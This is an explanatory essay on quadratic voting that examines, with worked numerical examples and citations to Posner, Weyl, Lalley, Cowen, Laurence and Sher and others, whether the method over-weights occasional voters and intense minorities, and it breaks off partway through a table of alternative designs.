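# Does quadratic voting give too much influence to rare voters and intense minorities?

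## Quadratic voting and the charge against it

Quadratic voting (QV) is a way of making collective decisions in which people buy votes, and v votes on a question cost v squared. One vote costs 1, two cost 4, three cost 9, and the side with more votes wins. The economist E. Glen Weyl proposed it for yes-or-no decisions in 2012 and developed it with the statistician Steven Lalley and the law professor Eric Posner. They wanted people who care more about a question to have more influence on it, without letting anyone simply buy the result. Critics say that QV gives too much influence to people who vote only now and then and to small groups who care a great deal about one issue.

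The standard in that complaint is one person, one vote, under which each participant casts a single equal vote on each question and the majority wins. A well-known weakness of this rule is that it ignores intensity, meaning how much a voter gains or loses from the outcome. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl 2015) gives the example of a town voting on a park. The park is worth $100 each to 10,000 residents, and 11,000 others would each pay $2 to stop it. The park loses, and the town forgoes a net gain of $978,000. Building it would have been the welfare-maximising outcome, the one with the greater sum of gains minus losses, counted equally across people.

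Majority rule goes wrong in this way when the gap in intensity is larger than the gap in numbers. In the park example, one side cares fifty times as much, while the other is only a tenth bigger. If the two sides had cared equally, majority rule would have rightly given the 11,000 the win. Posner and Weyl think the same problem occurs in real elections. Their main example is Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California with 52 percent of the vote. They calculate that the ban could have been welfare-maximising only if the supporters who made up the winning margin valued it at $18,750 apiece, which they find hard to believe. The calculation rests on guesses, including that a same-sex couple would pay $100,000 for the right to marry, so it makes their case plausible but is not a measurement.

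### Two ways to pay

In the money form of QV, anyone may buy as many votes as she likes, for or against, and the authority running the vote returns the money to the public in equal shares. If a town of 1,000 people pays in $10,000, everyone gets $10 back. Whichever side wins, a resident who bought three votes for $9 gains a net $1, and one who bought twelve for $144 loses a net $134.

One worry about letting people buy votes with money is that it favors the rich, who part with $100 more easily than the poor. Posner and Weyl argued in 2015 that this version of quadratic voting would still treat people more equitably than majority rule does. By their 2018 book, *Radical Markets*, they had switched from literal vote buying to a version in which all voters receive the same number of credits, according to a symposium abstract on Election Law Blog.

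These voice credits are an artificial currency, given equally to all voters, that can be spent only on votes. The University of Chicago Law School's *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market* explains that people could save credits for the issues they know or care most about. According to the Independent Institute's review of the book, the squares of the votes a person casts on each question, added up over an election cycle, may not exceed the credits she has. With 100 credits she can cast ten votes on one question, five on each of four questions, or one on each of a hundred.

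| Votes on one question | Total cost | Cost of the last vote | Votes per credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 0.10 |

Under this rule, w credits give a voter √w votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a study of voting in organisations that run on blockchains, gives the example of a token holder who has 100 times the balance of a small holder but only ten times the votes. That ratio holds only while each person has one account. A holder who splits the same balance evenly among n accounts multiplies her votes by √n, because the first votes from each account take fewer credits than later ones.

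When quadratic voting uses voice credits, people who sit out a vote accumulate credits they can spend only on later votes, whereas when it uses money, they keep dollars they can spend on anything. So the complaint about rare voters applies mostly to voice credits, while the complaint about intense minorities applies to both forms.

### Why the price is the square

Take a voter who stands to gain u if her side wins. An extra vote is worth something to her only if it changes the outcome, and the chance that it does is her pivotality, p. Each vote therefore brings her an expected gain of pu. Casting v votes costs v², and that cost rises at a rate of 2v for each further bit of vote. She keeps buying while the next bit brings in more than it costs, and stops where the two are equal:

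pu = 2v, so v = pu/2.

If p is the same for everybody, each person buys votes in proportion to her stake. With opponents' stakes and votes counted as negative, the vote total is p/2 times the sum of all the stakes, so it is positive exactly when the gains outweigh the losses. Nobody has to report her stake, and nobody has to know the true value of p, since p scales everyone's purchases equally. For the same reason, a price of 10v² would cut everyone's votes to a tenth and leave the result unchanged.

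The economist Steve Landsburg gives a version with whole votes in *Quadratic Voting*, a post on his blog The Big Questions. If a vote is worth $8 to you, you buy a fourth vote for $7 and turn down a fifth at $9. Your cousin, who values a vote at $24, three times as much as you do, buys twelve, three times as many.

Posner and Weyl give an example in which thirty people vote on a project. Ten, like Anne, would gain $1,600 from it; ten, like Bruce, would lose $800; and ten, like Carla, would lose $400. Everyone thinks a vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the outcome. Each vote is therefore worth $16 to Anne, so she buys eight, while Bruce buys four and Carla two. The project passes by 80 votes to 60, where majority rule would have rejected it by twenty to ten. Anne pays $64, Bruce $16 and Carla $4, and each person gets a $28 refund. Carla gains $24 from the voting itself but loses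 $400 from the project.

Linear pricing would not work the same way, because each extra vote costs the same and a voter can put everything on one question without penalty. Posner and Weyl imagine votes that cost $1 each and shift the chance of winning by one percentage point. Pro, who would gain $1,000 from a project, values a vote at $10 and buys many. Con, who would lose $50, values a vote at 50 cents and buys none. If the town had 21 people like Con, they would stand to lose $1,050 in total, more than Pro would gain, but they would still buy no votes and Pro would win.

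Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, place quadratic voting and one person, one vote on a single scale, where v votes cost v to the power a. A voter then buys votes in proportion to her stake raised to the power 1/(a − 1). When a is 2, votes are proportional to stakes. When a is 1.5, someone with double the stake buys four times the votes, and when a is 1.1 she buys about a thousand times as many. As a falls towards 1, the most intense voter becomes a dictator. When a is 3, double the stake buys only 1.4 times the votes, and as a grows without limit everyone buys exactly one vote, as under one person, one vote. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price gives the right answer for every set of stakes, every number of voters and every shared value of p.

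Critics dispute several of the proof's assumptions. One is that all voters share the same p. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) shows that this is not strictly true, though it nearly holds for most voters in a large electorate. Another is that voters act independently. In *Plurality*, a book Weyl co-wrote, the promise of the greatest good for the greatest number applies "when individual action is independent".

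The assumption that matters most for rare voters is about the credits. In the credit form, Lalley and Weyl measure stakes in credits. They assume that each voter has a large stock and many later questions to spend it on, so each credit she saves has a steady value to her. They also assume that society considers the starting distribution, such as equal shares, fair, in the sense that the best outcome is defined as the one with the largest total value in credits. The theorem therefore takes the fairness of the budgets as given, so a critic can accept the proof and still think that equal budgets favour people who seldom vote.

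### The charge in five premises

The complaint tends to arrive in fragments, from people worried about different things. Assembled into one argument, it runs as follows.

1. Everyone has the same budget, although some people vote on nearly everything and others on almost nothing.
2. The first few votes on any question are cheap.
3. So people who appear seldom, or who care about one thing, outvote regular participants on the questions where they do appear.
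4. The influence they have there exceeds their fair share.
5. This is true on average, over the range of situations in which people might use QV, and not only in examples chosen to show it.

Suppose a town gives every resident 100 credits a year and puts 25 questions to a vote. A regular participant who cares about all of them equally spends 4 credits on each and casts two votes every time. Her neighbour ignores 24 of the questions, spends all 100 credits on the last one and casts ten votes. On that question the neighbour has as much influence as five regular participants. She would have the influence of one under one person, one vote, and of twenty-five under linear pricing. Quadratic pricing therefore reduces the advantage of concentrating credits but doesn't remove it. Over the year the regular participant casts fifty votes and her neighbour casts ten, but whether that makes up for the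 neighbour's advantage on the one question depends on what counts as a fair share.

Cheap first votes help occasional voters when there are many of them. A hundred occasional voters who spend one credit each cast 100 votes, and a single opponent would need 10,000 credits to match them. But regulars can buy cheap first votes too, and the steep price of later votes limits the neighbour to ten votes. The price schedule therefore helps a crowd of occasional voters and restrains a lone enthusiast, so the charge needs the first premise, unequal participation, to show that the advantage is unfair.

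One commenter on Landsburg's post raised a version of the charge by asking whether unused credits would keep accumulating. If so, the commenter thought, politicians would start courting non-voters, perhaps by promising lower taxes to people who had spent years in hospital or prison. Another predicted that many Scots would save all their credits for an independence referendum. He added that this might not be a bad thing, since it would leave decisions about street lights to people who care about them. Saving credits this way can be seen as an abuse or as the system working as intended, and the same question arises when a bloc of legislators saves its credits for a few bills.

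In *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (Marginal Revolution, 2015), the economist Tyler Cowen objects to rewarding intense minorities at all. Kaplow and Kominers argue in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* (2016) that the core theory assumes everyone votes, but in practice people decide whether to vote, so both the electorate and the number of votes cast may differ from what the theory predicts.

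Other critics worry more about organised groups than about intense voters. When the forum LessWrong was planning to choose its best posts by QV, a sceptic in the thread *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* argued that the mathematics assumes individuals strategise alone, whereas strategic voting mostly appears where there are factions, which strategise as groups. He was about 70 percent confident in each step of that argument. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that well-coordinated groups already have disproportionate influence under one person, one vote, so a critic would have to show that QV makes this worse.

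The argument needs the fifth premise because it requires this comparison. Anyone can construct a case in which a few rare voters carry a decision that the regulars had good reason to oppose, but anyone can also construct a case like the park. A minority victory, a decision won by the side with fewer supporters, doesn't count against QV until someone has looked at the stakes, because the park would have been a minority victory too. To show that rare voters and intense minorities get too much influence in general, a critic has to specify the scenarios (group sizes, intensities, participation and how people behave) and how much weight each has in the average.

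## What "disproportionate influence" could mean

Any claim that a group has disproportionate influence depends on a standard of fair influence. Critics of QV seldom state theirs, and there are at least five candidates. Under four of them, one vote each is fair when everybody votes on everything and cares about everything equally. Under the fifth, each group should win decisions in proportion to its size, so one vote each isn't enough, because a minority can still lose every time. The standards differ more when some people care more than others or vote less often, which are the cases in dispute.

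Suppose a town of 100 residents votes on sixteen yes-or-no questions and gives each resident 16 voice credits. One question is whether to close a bus line. Seventy residents want to close it. They have a stake of 1 in each of the sixteen questions, so they spread their credits evenly and cast one vote on each. The other thirty ride the bus and have a stake of 4 in keeping it. They disagree with the seventy on the other fifteen questions too but care little about them, so they spend all 16 credits on the bus line and cast four votes each. The bus line stays open by 120 votes to 70, and the seventy win the other fifteen questions.

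| Standard | Fair share for the thirty | What they got | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes on each question | 1 vote each on the bus line | 4 votes each | Too much |
| Equal total votes over all questions | 16 votes each, like the seventy | 4 votes each | Too little |
| Decisions won in proportion to numbers | About 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 | Too little |
| Votes in proportion to stakes | 4 votes for every 1 an opponent casts on the bus line | 4 to 1 | Fair |
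| Equal credits to spend | 16 credits each | 16 credits each | Fair |

### Testing the five standards

The standard behind one person, one vote is that everyone gets an equal vote on each question. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that its appeal comes from elections in which everyone has about the same stake. They think equal votes no longer show equal respect when people with little at stake can overrule people with a great deal at stake. They also point out that intensity already affects ordinary voting, because people who care little may abstain. If 41 of the seventy cared too little to vote on the bus line, the thirty would save it by 30 votes to 29.

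A critic who believes everyone should have equal votes will think QV gives intense voters too much influence whenever they buy more votes than others. This position is coherent, but it makes the fourth premise true by definition. The critic is objecting to the purpose of QV, so no experiment or simulation could settle the disagreement.

Some political theorists also defend equal vote totals. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) discusses a proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. In the town, that amounts to linear pricing, with one vote for each credit. The thirty would then cast sixteen votes each for the bus line and save it by 480 votes to 70. Equal totals would give occasional voters more say on the one question they turn up for than quadratic voting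 does, so a critic can't appeal to equal totals to show that quadratic voting gives them too much.

Angell and Huseby reject equal totals for a different reason. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and come to have the same interest in Australia's border rules. A French vote has more influence on the world than a Swedish one, so equalising their total voting power would mean giving Albert a smaller say in Australia than Brita. Angell and Huseby think this treats voting power as worth equalising for its own sake, regardless of how much control it gives people over their lives.

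The complaint that a group wins too often assumes that groups should win decisions in proportion to their numbers. By that standard, one person, one vote does worse than QV in the town, since the thirty would lose all sixteen questions under majority rule. The standard also ignores how much is at stake in each question. Posner and Weyl describe projects that each give two groups 100 each and cost a third group 300, with the groups taking turns at losing. After three projects, every group has won twice and lost once, but every group is 100 worse off.

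The standard closest to what the designers of QV wanted is that votes should be proportional to stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey state a general principle of democracy that each person's power in a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. They prove that if each person's votes equal the size of her gain or loss, and everyone votes for her own interests, the option with the greater total benefit wins. Their total can also give extra weight to the worst off. The proof is little more than addition, since each side's votes add up to what its members stand to gain or lose.

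Angell and Huseby also support giving people votes in proportion to their stakes, though they value people's control over their own lives more than total welfare. In their example, three people vote on three questions, each of which matters immensely to a different person and hardly at all to the other two. With equal votes, each person loses two to one on the question that matters most to her, but she wins it if votes are in proportion to stakes.

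QV with voice credits automatically satisfies the standard of equal credits, so the standard needs independent support. In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's account of equality to argue that people have equal power when each may impose the same burden on everyone else. But this supports a modified QV, in which votes cost more credits on questions that matter more to other people. If the rest of the town gives one issue four times the weight of another, the same budget should move the outcome on that issue only half as far. Ordinary QV charges the same number of credits for a given number of votes on either issue.

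Their model, which deals with decisions along a scale such as the size of a budget, also shows how credits differ from money. They argue that without money, there is no way to find out the absolute size of anyone's stake, only how much a person cares about one question compared with others. With a single issue, their equal-power outcome is the median of what people want. Similarly, if the bus line were the town's only question and unspent credits expired, everyone would spend all 16 credits on it, casting four votes each, and the seventy would win by 280 votes to 120.

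The last two standards agree about the bus line only because of the stakes in the example. Suppose the thirty cared no more about the line than the seventy do, but had no interest in the other questions, and unspent credits expired. The thirty would still spend all their credits on the line and cast four votes each. Everyone would still have equal credits, but the thirty would have four times the votes that their stakes justify, and the line would survive although closing it would do more good. A critic of rare voters should therefore measure influence against stakes, which makes the fourth premise a claim that can be true or false.

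### Whether intensity deserves weight

Giving weight to intensity is an old idea. Posner and Weyl mention the Spartan assembly. Citizens there voted by shouting, and judges shut in a nearby house decided which cry was louder, so a fervent minority could beat a lukewarm majority. Cowen thinks modern democracies should be wary of bringing this back.

In his Marginal Revolution post, Tyler Cowen argues that politics should mainly encourage better preferences and a lasting consensus, and that turning people's present preferences into the right outcomes matters less. He thinks intense minorities would see a voting rule that rewards intensity as a new route to power, which would help them recruit and raise money. Lalley and Weyl open with same-sex marriage as their example. Cowen would like to see it legal throughout the United States, but he asks whether they would ever have opened with the anti-abortion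 movement instead. He admires the subtle social pressures that discourage extremism in the Nordic democracies, but grants that intense American minorities have produced good ideas, including environmentalism.

In *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, Posner considers two readings of Cowen's objection. The first is that QV would lead intense groups to behave disruptively. Posner expects the opposite. Under majority rule, he says, an outvoted minority can get its way only by making life miserable for the majority through strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience. QV would give the minority a peaceful alternative that partly compensates the majority. The minority would also keep trying to persuade people, because buying votes soon becomes expensive.

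If Cowen instead means that QV would make moderate people extreme, Posner replies that there is no good theory of how preferences change. People who always lose might drop their convictions, but he thinks they are just as likely to give up on the political system.

Posner is right that persuasion would still be worthwhile under QV. Suppose a movement has thirty members who cast two votes each, and it wants to double its total from 60 votes to 120. If it stirs up its members until each casts four votes, they spend 480 credits in all. If it instead recruits thirty more people who cast two votes each, all sixty spend only 240. Still, stirring up members who already vote gains nothing under one person, one vote, while under QV it can double their votes. Cowen is therefore right that QV adds a reward for stoking intensity, although the extra votes use credits that members could have spent on other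 issues.

Neither of them has evidence about how large the effect would be. The Nordic countries and the United States both give each voter an equal vote, so the difference in extremism between them is little evidence of what QV would do in either. Posner's claim about protest is plausible but equally untested. His point about compensation also depends on the money form of QV, in which the majority receives a share of what the minority pays. With credits, the majority is compensated by the minority having fewer votes left for other questions.

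### Strong feelings and serious harm

Even someone who thinks that stakes should count may not want strong feelings to count. In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) gave the classic example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's willingness to make that sacrifice does not give him as strong a claim to other people's help as a hungry person has. Scanlon distinguishes standards based only on people's own preferences from objective ones, and argues that most of us use objective ones to judge how urgent a claim is. QV relies on preferences, so if the monument builder and a woman about to lose her home each spend 16 credits, each casts four votes.

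Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes objectively, by how a decision affects a person's interests, understood as human flourishing. They say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to justify extra power. This could change the result on the bus line. Suppose ten of the thirty need the bus to reach the hospital, while the other twenty just love old buses and would lose no more if the line closed than a typical resident would if it stayed. If stakes are measured by feelings, the thirty have a total of 120 against the seventy's 70, and the line should stay. If they are measured by interests, the ten count 4 each and the twenty count 1 each, for a total of 60, and the line should close.

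People can also have too little influence over a decision that seriously harms them, because they don't feel strongly about it or don't have a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention future generations, people with severe cognitive disabilities, and women who have come to support arrangements that keep them subordinate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees cast the votes of people who can't represent themselves. Neither QV nor one person, one vote in its ordinary form provides for this.

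Some interests arguably shouldn't count at all. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable way of weighting votes must exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Posner and Weyl's calculation about Proposition 8 doesn't exclude them, so it implies that the ban on same-sex marriage would have been the right outcome if its supporters had valued it highly enough. Someone who thinks that no amount of disapproval could justify denying people the right to marry will see this as giving a hostile group too much influence, even when the calculation is correct. The objection applies equally to majority rule, under which the ban passed.

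The problem with an objective standard is that someone has to apply it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to use a theory of justice to measure stakes. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that this scheme would settle the disagreement before anyone had voted. Scanlon himself found the reasons for using objective standards inconclusive and possibly circular. QV needs no judge of stakes because people show their own by buying votes, but it therefore can't separate the patients from the bus enthusiasts. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much one trusts the people who would otherwise judge the stakes.

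### Wealth

The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher argue in *Ethical Considerations on Quadratic Voting* (2017) that wealth distorts the measure further when people buy votes with money. Let u be how much an outcome matters to a voter's well-being, and let b be the well-being she would lose by giving up a dollar. She is willing to pay u/b dollars for the outcome, and under QV she buys votes in proportion to that amount. A utilitarian would want her to buy them in proportion to u. A dollar matters less to a rich person, so b is smaller and she buys more votes for the same u. If b is inversely proportional to wealth, someone four times as rich with the same u buys four times as many votes.

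Suppose the town votes on the bus line with money. Each of the thirty would pay $4 to keep it, and each of the seventy would pay $1 to close it. If everyone is equally rich, the thirty have more at stake, and QV is right to keep the line. If the thirty are four times as rich, their $4 represents the same well-being as the others' $1, so the totals in well-being are 30 for keeping the line and 70 for closing it. QV would still keep the line by the same margin, while majority rule would close it, which is the better decision.

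Laurence and Sher work out when majority rule and QV each pick the wrong outcome if all the rich are on one side and all the poor on the other. With thirty rich residents, seventy poor ones and the same fourfold gap in wealth, majority rule fails when a poor resident's real stake is less than about 0.43 of a rich one's. QV fails when that ratio is between 0.43 and 1.71. Above 1.71, the poor win under both rules, which is the right outcome. But if opinions on a question are spread the same way among rich and poor, the distortion cancels out and QV picks the best outcome. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often questions divide people by wealth, and Laurence and Sher think nobody knows that.

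An economist might reply that the winners could compensate the losers. In Laurence and Sher's example, Ann and Bob would each pay $1 to stop a project and Carol would pay $3 to have it. If the project goes ahead and Carol gives the others $1.33 each, all three end up about 33 cents better off than without it. But getting her to pay is difficult. A quadratic vote on the transfer would be deadlocked, because the losers would gain exactly what the winners would lose. Laurence and Sher conclude that a voting rule should be judged by what will happen, which may not include the compensation.

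They also consider giving the poor a discount, so that one vote costs, say, 1 percent of a person's wealth and two votes cost 4 percent. In their model this solves the problem. They doubt it would work as a real voting rule, because someone would have to decide how much a dollar matters to people at each level of wealth, and many people would find any wealth test for voting offensive.

Laurence and Sher's other objection doesn't depend on outcomes. They hold that major public decisions are legitimate only if citizens have an equal opportunity to influence them, though citizens need not use it equally. If Ann and Bob are equally rich and Ann buys more votes because she cares more, Bob has no complaint, but he does have one if he is too poor to buy votes. Posner and Weyl argue that QV would be fairer than the present system, in which money already influences politics. Laurence and Sher answer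 that an advantage for the rich is worse when it is written into the voting rule than when it is informal, because by adopting such a rule society tells poorer citizens that it does not care about giving them an equal say.

*Impartiality and democracy*, a paper on vote trading, observes that philosophers have mostly argued about selling votes for cash, while economists have turned to credits. It lists two objections to cash sales, that they leave the poor more politically disadvantaged and that selling a vote is wrong in itself. Laurence and Sher's objections also apply to money, and they call QV with an artificial currency promising, by analogy with property. If two people jointly own one object, neither can take control of it by saying that she cares about it more. If they own a whole collection, they can fairly agree to divide it, which is roughly what equal credits allow voters to do.

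This defence is weaker for people who vote on few questions. With credits, b in Laurence and Sher's formula is what a voter gives up elsewhere by spending one more credit. That may be a lot for someone who cares about many questions, but it is close to zero for someone with nothing else to vote on and no use for leftover credits. She will spend credits on a question she barely cares about as readily as a millionaire spends dollars.

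## Voters who take part in few decisions

A voter who cares about only one question has no reason to hold credits back from it. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formally defines QV with credits so that a voter's payoff depends only on which options win, which means leftover credits are worth nothing to her. The size of her advantage over other voters depends on how many questions she ignores.

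Suppose a town decides K questions a year and gives each resident K credits. A regular participant who cares equally about every question spends one credit and casts one vote on each. Someone who takes part in only m of the decisions can spend K/m credits on each, which gives her √(K/m) votes per question, or √(mK) votes over the year.

The table compares the results for sixteen questions with those under linear pricing, at one credit per vote, and under one person, one vote. The last row shows the regular participant.

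| Questions she votes on | QV: votes on each | QV: total | Linear: votes on each | Linear: total | One person, one vote: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

For someone who votes on only one question, QV is exactly midway, in ratio terms, between one person, one vote and linear pricing. If she has 16 credits, QV gives her four votes, which is four times the one vote she would get under one person, one vote and a quarter of the 16 she would get under linear pricing.

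The table assumes that regulars spread their votes evenly under linear pricing, which they probably wouldn't. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) compares QV with a system that gives voters a few bonus votes to place wherever they like, with no penalty for placing them together. Casella and Sanchez explain that in a large electorate, the best strategy is usually to put all the bonus votes on one proposal. Many regulars would therefore become one-question voters too under linear pricing.

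RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes QV, argues on its page about the method that people who shout about one issue have much less voice left for the others. This restrains people who care about several issues, but a resident with no interest in the other fifteen questions gives up nothing she wanted.

### Saving credits from one election to the next

The square-root rule also applies when people save credits. Suppose each election has one question and every voter receives one credit per election. Someone who skips eight elections and votes in the ninth has nine credits, so she casts three votes. If each vote took one credit, she would cast nine. Someone who votes every time casts one vote in each of the nine elections. The three-to-one ratio in the ninth election doesn't depend on how many credits each voter receives per election. Landsburg's post describes a version in which voters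 receive perhaps 100 credits a year. With one question a year, a regular voter would cast ten votes on it, and someone with nine years' credits would cast thirty.

Each further election a voter skips adds less to the votes she can cast later. If she skips one election, she gives up one vote and gains only about 0.4 of a vote in the next. Skipping three elections out of four doubles her votes in the fourth, and she would have to skip ninety-nine out of a hundred to cast ten times as many votes as a regular voter. Saving all her credits makes sense only if she doesn't care about the elections she skips. If one question in nine matters three times as much to a regular voter as each of the others, her best plan is to cast about 2.2 votes on that question and 0.7 on each of the rest.

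The worry that politicians would court habitual non-voters is only partly right. Persuading someone who has missed eight elections brings a candidate three votes instead of one, but the candidate also has to get her to the polls, and she rarely votes.

Saving credits gives voters an advantage only over people who have abstained less. If all Scots saved equally for an independence referendum, they would cast equal numbers of votes. Older people, however, can save for longer than younger ones. A voter with forty years of unspent credits would cast 6.3 votes for each one cast by a neighbour who had just received her first grant.

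### Small budgets and cheap first votes

Each additional vote a person casts on a question takes more credits than the last, so the same number of credits produces more votes when more people share it. If N people split S credits equally and spend them all on one side of a question, they cast √(NS) votes in total.

The low number of credits needed for a first vote works against an individual rare voter with a full budget, although critics of QV count it in her favour. If she spends sixteen credits on a decision, she gets four votes, at four credits a vote. Regular voters spread their credits thinly and spend one credit a vote. Sixteen regulars who oppose her therefore spend the same total and win by sixteen votes to four.

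A large group does benefit from the fact that each person's first vote takes only one credit. Suppose twenty enthusiasts spend sixteen credits each on a skate park and cast eighty votes in total. A hundred residents who each spend one credit against it will defeat it, although the enthusiasts have spent more than three times as many credits. But these residents are unlikely to be rare voters, since people who spend one credit out of sixteen are presumably saving the other fifteen for other decisions.

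Someone with several accounts can get around the square-root rule. *Concave is the New Linear* points out that Lalley and Weyl's proof assumes that nobody has more than one account.

Rare voters can also get more votes from their credits without cheating, by trading. Georgescu and colleagues show that two voters with different priorities can often swap votes across questions so that every vote total stays the same and neither uses more credits. They could then use the credits they save to buy more votes. Suppose four residents each care about a different question and have sixteen credits each. Acting alone, each casts four votes on her own question. If all four instead spend four credits on each of the four questions, each question gets eight votes. Sixteen such residents with sixteen questions could get sixteen votes on each, as many as under linear pricing. They would need to trust one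 another, because with a secret ballot nobody can check that the others kept the bargain.

### How many votes a stake buys

Whether four votes is too many depends on how much the rare voter has at stake. Casella and Sanchez wrote in 2019 that no full theory explained how people would use credits across several questions, but their appendix gives a simple model that Weyl suggested.

Take a voter with a budget of B credits and a stake of u₁ in the first question, u₂ in the second, and so on up to K. Assume that an extra vote has the same chance p of changing the outcome on every question, however many votes she has already cast. If she has cast v votes on question k, a further bit of vote brings an expected gain at the rate puₖ and uses up credits at the rate 2v. Each credit she spends there therefore brings her puₖ/2v. If a credit would do more for her on another question, she should move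 it, so she ends up with the same gain per credit everywhere. Call that common gain λ. Then

vₖ = puₖ/2λ.

Her votes are proportional to her stakes, as they are when people pay with money. With credits, however, the budget sets the scale. The squares of her votes must add up to B, and this gives

vₖ = √B × uₖ / √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_K²).

The chance p cancels out, and the denominator is the norm of her stakes. If two voters have the same stake in a question, the one who cares more about the other questions has a larger norm and so casts fewer votes on it.

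If everyone has the same norm, everyone's votes are the same multiple of their stakes, and the side with the greater total stake always wins. Casella and Sanchez suggest that norms could be similar when there are very many issues. That is plausible for people who care about most of the issues, since their strong and weak concerns would average out. But when the added issues don't matter to a rare voter, her stakes in them are zero, so her norm stays the same while everyone else's grows.

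Suppose a rare voter has a stake of s in one question and a regular voter has a stake of r in each of K questions. The norms of their stakes are s and r√K, so with K credits each, the rare voter casts √K votes on her one question and the regular voter casts one vote on each of the K questions. Neither number depends on s or r, so with sixteen questions the rare voter casts four votes whether the outcome would change her life or barely affect her.

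If she and the regular voter have equal stakes in that question, she has four times the votes her stake justifies. If their total stakes over the year are equal, her stake in this question is sixteen times the regular voter's, and she has only a quarter of the votes it justifies. QV weights the two voters correctly when her stake in the question is four times the regular voter's.

| Her stake compared with a regular's | One person, one vote | QV | Linear pricing, regulars spread evenly |
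|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4 times too much weight | 16 times too much | 64 times too much |
| Equal | Right | 4 times too much | 16 times too much |
| 4 times | 4 times too little | Right | 4 times too much |
| 16 times | 16 times too little | 4 times too little | Right |

If we know only that a rare voter's stake is between one and sixteen times a regular voter's, we have a reason to prefer QV. Its error is at most fourfold, while each of the other rules can be off by a factor of sixteen. By the same measure, QV does better than one person, one vote whenever the rare voter's stake is more than twice the regular voter's. The critics' case is strongest when rare voters care as much as regular voters do, or less.

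Both kinds of rare voter surely exist. A nurse on night shifts who ignores local politics until the council proposes to demolish her street has a very large stake. The owner of a holiday cottage who votes only on parking rules, because nothing else in the town concerns him, may care about parking roughly as much as his neighbours do. QV gives both of them four votes. The theory cannot establish how common each kind is. Kaplow and Kominers (2024) point out in *Voter Turnout and Votes Cast Under Quadratic Voting* that the factors that bring people out to vote may also influence how many votes they cast, so the mix also depends on who turns out.

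This is consistent with the theorem of Lalley and Weyl, which measures stakes in credits. In the model, a voter's gain per credit, λ, is proportional to the voter's norm. When the rare voter and the regular have equal stakes in the question, the last credit brings the regular four times as much, so the rare voter's stake measured in credits is four times as large as the regular's.

Whether QV gives concentrated voters too much or too little influence can also depend on how their stakes are measured. In Casella and Sanchez's experiment, each person divided 100 points among four propositions according to how important they were, so everyone had the same total stake. Someone who put all her points on one proposition had four times the stake in it of someone who gave each proposition 25. In their simplified QV ballot, a person could cast four votes of weight 1 on different propositions, three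 of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5, or one of weight 2. The most concentrated voter therefore had only twice the weight on that proposition of one who spread her votes evenly, which was half what she should have had by the points measure.

*The quadratic vote tallying circuit*, part of the documentation for MACI, a system for private voting on blockchains, claims that quadratic voting "over-privileges neither concentrated nor diffuse interests". This is true if everyone's stakes have the same norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If people instead have equal stakes on each question that affects them, quadratic voting favors concentrated interests, and if their stakes add up to the same total, it favors diffuse ones.

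### When the error changes a result

Giving rare voters too much weight does no harm if they divide in the same way as everyone else. Suppose 100 regulars vote on a skate park, 60 against and 40 in favour, and each has a stake of 1 in this and in fifteen other questions. Ten rare voters, also with a stake of 1 in the park, join in and cast four votes each, while the regulars cast one. If five of the ten take each side, the park loses by 80 votes to 60, which is the right result. If all ten want the park, it wins by 80 to 60, although the total stakes are 60 against and 50 in favour. If the ten had a stake of 4 each, the park would win by the same margin, and that would be the right result. The error therefore matters more when rare voters share an interest, and most when they act as a bloc.

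A rare voter's advantage can be more than fourfold when regular voters care mostly about one issue. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) warns that a single credit pool for all topics would invite "distraction politics", in which sensational controversies draw voting power away from subtler issues and leave those issues to the special interests that care about them. Under the quadratic formula, if a headline question matters ten times as much to regulars as each of the other fifteen, they spend about fourteen of their sixteen credits on it and cast only 0.37 of a vote on each of the others. A rare voter who votes on just one of those fifteen still casts four votes, almost as many as eleven regulars combined, even if she cares no more about it than they do.

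The formula assumes that every vote has the same chance of mattering. Casella and Sanchez call this assumption strong and unlikely to hold in general, though they note that the formula still describes what voters do if they believe it. Regulars who think some questions are closer than others will move credits to the close ones, but the rare voter has nowhere to move hers. She will therefore outweigh regulars by the most on questions that look settled, where her extra votes are least likely to change the result. That makes the problem somewhat smaller, unless regulars misjudge which questions are settled.

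### Designs that limit the advantage

A town that worries about rare voters could keep QV but change its design. The table shows how some alternative designs treat a resident who votes on one question out of sixteen. The last column shows how large her stake would have to be, relative to a regular voter's, for her weight to be exactly right.

| Design | Her votes | A regular's votes | Right when her stake is |
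|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QV, 16 credits | 4 | 1 | 4 times as large |
| Separate pools of 4 questions and 4 credits | 2 | 1 | 2 times as large |
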